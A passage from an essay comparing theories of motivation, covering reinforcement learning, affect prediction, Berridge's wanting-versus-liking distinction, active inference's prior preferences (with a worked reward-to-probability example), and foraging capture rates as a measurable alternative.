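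His answer distinguishes the theory from some kinds of reinforcement learning better than from reinforcement learning as a whole. MuZero also runs a new search before each move. An agent that predicted affect a short way ahead and chose the action with the highest prediction would count as reinforcement learning in Byrnes's broad sense. To that extent, Cao's suspicion was right and the difference is one of vocabulary.

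Shenhav's account goes beyond terminology in predicting that the same representation of an outcome drives both reflexive and deliberate behaviour. Many researchers assume separate representations. Suppose a person pulls back from a growling dog and later takes a longer route home to avoid it. Recordings showing that the brain represented the dog's bite in unrelated ways on the two occasions would count against Shenhav's prediction.

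If, as Berridge's distinction allows, an addict can strongly want a drug without expecting to enjoy it, anticipated pleasure doesn't explain the wanting. Shenhav could reply that the addict expects to feel worse without the drug, and Skyler's results suggest that such expectations are powerful. But Berridge also allows that somebody could seek a drug while expecting to feel no better with it than without it. Shenhav's hypothesis doesn't, unless he explains the choice after the fact by adding some expected feeling.

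### Expected states in place of rewards

Active inference, a theory based on Karl Friston's free energy principle, does without the word "reward". On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensations. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise the prediction or move the body to make it come true. For example, if a person is cold but their brain predicts warmth, they put on a sweater.

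Many versions describe what an organism seeks as "prior preferences", a set of probabilities in which the desirable states are the likely ones. In the model by Sennesh and colleagues, the cost of a state is

cost = −log(probability of the state under the preferences),

so states that the preferences make likely have low costs. A designer can turn ordinary rewards into such probabilities. Suppose television has a reward of 2 and the gym 3. Raising e (about 2.718) to these powers gives 7.4 and 20.1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The costs are then 1.31 and 0.31. The gym is still ahead by 1, so replacing the rewards with preferences makes no difference to the choice.

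Sennesh and colleagues acknowledge that their cost is the negative of a reward function used in one kind of reinforcement learning, and that it can represent any control objective. If this were the whole of active inference, the dispute about reward would be purely verbal.

Their full theory also includes a penalty for surprising sensations and another for beliefs that depart from the brain's model of the world. Other things being equal, an agent with these penalties should favour the evening it can predict better. A reinforcement learning researcher could add a penalty for surprise to the reward and get similar behaviour. The theories therefore make different predictions only if their supporters say beforehand which terms each theory includes and how much weight each term gets.

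Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *The utilitarian brain*, argue that the free energy principle lacks an adequate notion of utility. They dispute the claim that valuing an outcome is just expecting it. They point out that people design cancer tests to avoid missing a cancer, even if that means more false alarms. If 1 sample in 100 is cancerous, a test that labeled every sample healthy would be right 99% of the time, but nobody would want it. The rare cases matter because missing one could be fatal, which their probability doesn't capture.

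People also work for things they don't expect. A student who thinks she will probably fail an exam may study hard in case she passes, and people have died for political causes they considered hopeless. A defender of the principle could say that, at some deeper level, the student "expects" to be someone who passes. Hemmatian and colleagues answer that this makes expectation so vague that the theory becomes almost untestable.

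The criticism succeeds against the idea that ordinary expectation can replace value, but it doesn't apply to models that give preferences their own probabilities, separate from the agent's forecasts. Hemmatian and colleagues explicitly exempt such models. The model by Sennesh and colleagues keeps the two separate, so its student can forecast a fail and still prefer a pass. But such preferences serve the same purpose as a reward function, so the exemption makes it harder to claim that the theory does without one.

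At the last debate, Hadi suggested that everyone present was describing the same thing, minimising some prediction error. Lowet's agents predict reward, for example, while Sennesh's predict bodily sensations relative to set points. Sensorimotor AI reports that Sennesh dismissed Hadi's suggestion as a "deepity", Daniel Dennett's word for a claim that sounds profound but is empty. Mathematicians can describe any stable system as reducing some quantity, and the difficult part is finding out which quantity.

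The capture rate meets this standard better than either "reward" or "prior preference", because a biologist can measure energy and time. If an animal averages 1.3 units of food a minute, including travel, and is trying to maximize that average, it should leave a bush once the yield there falls below 1.3. An animal that regularly stays much longer must be doing something other than maximizing its average. Nobody yet knows what the corresponding units would be for a person choosing between television and the gym.
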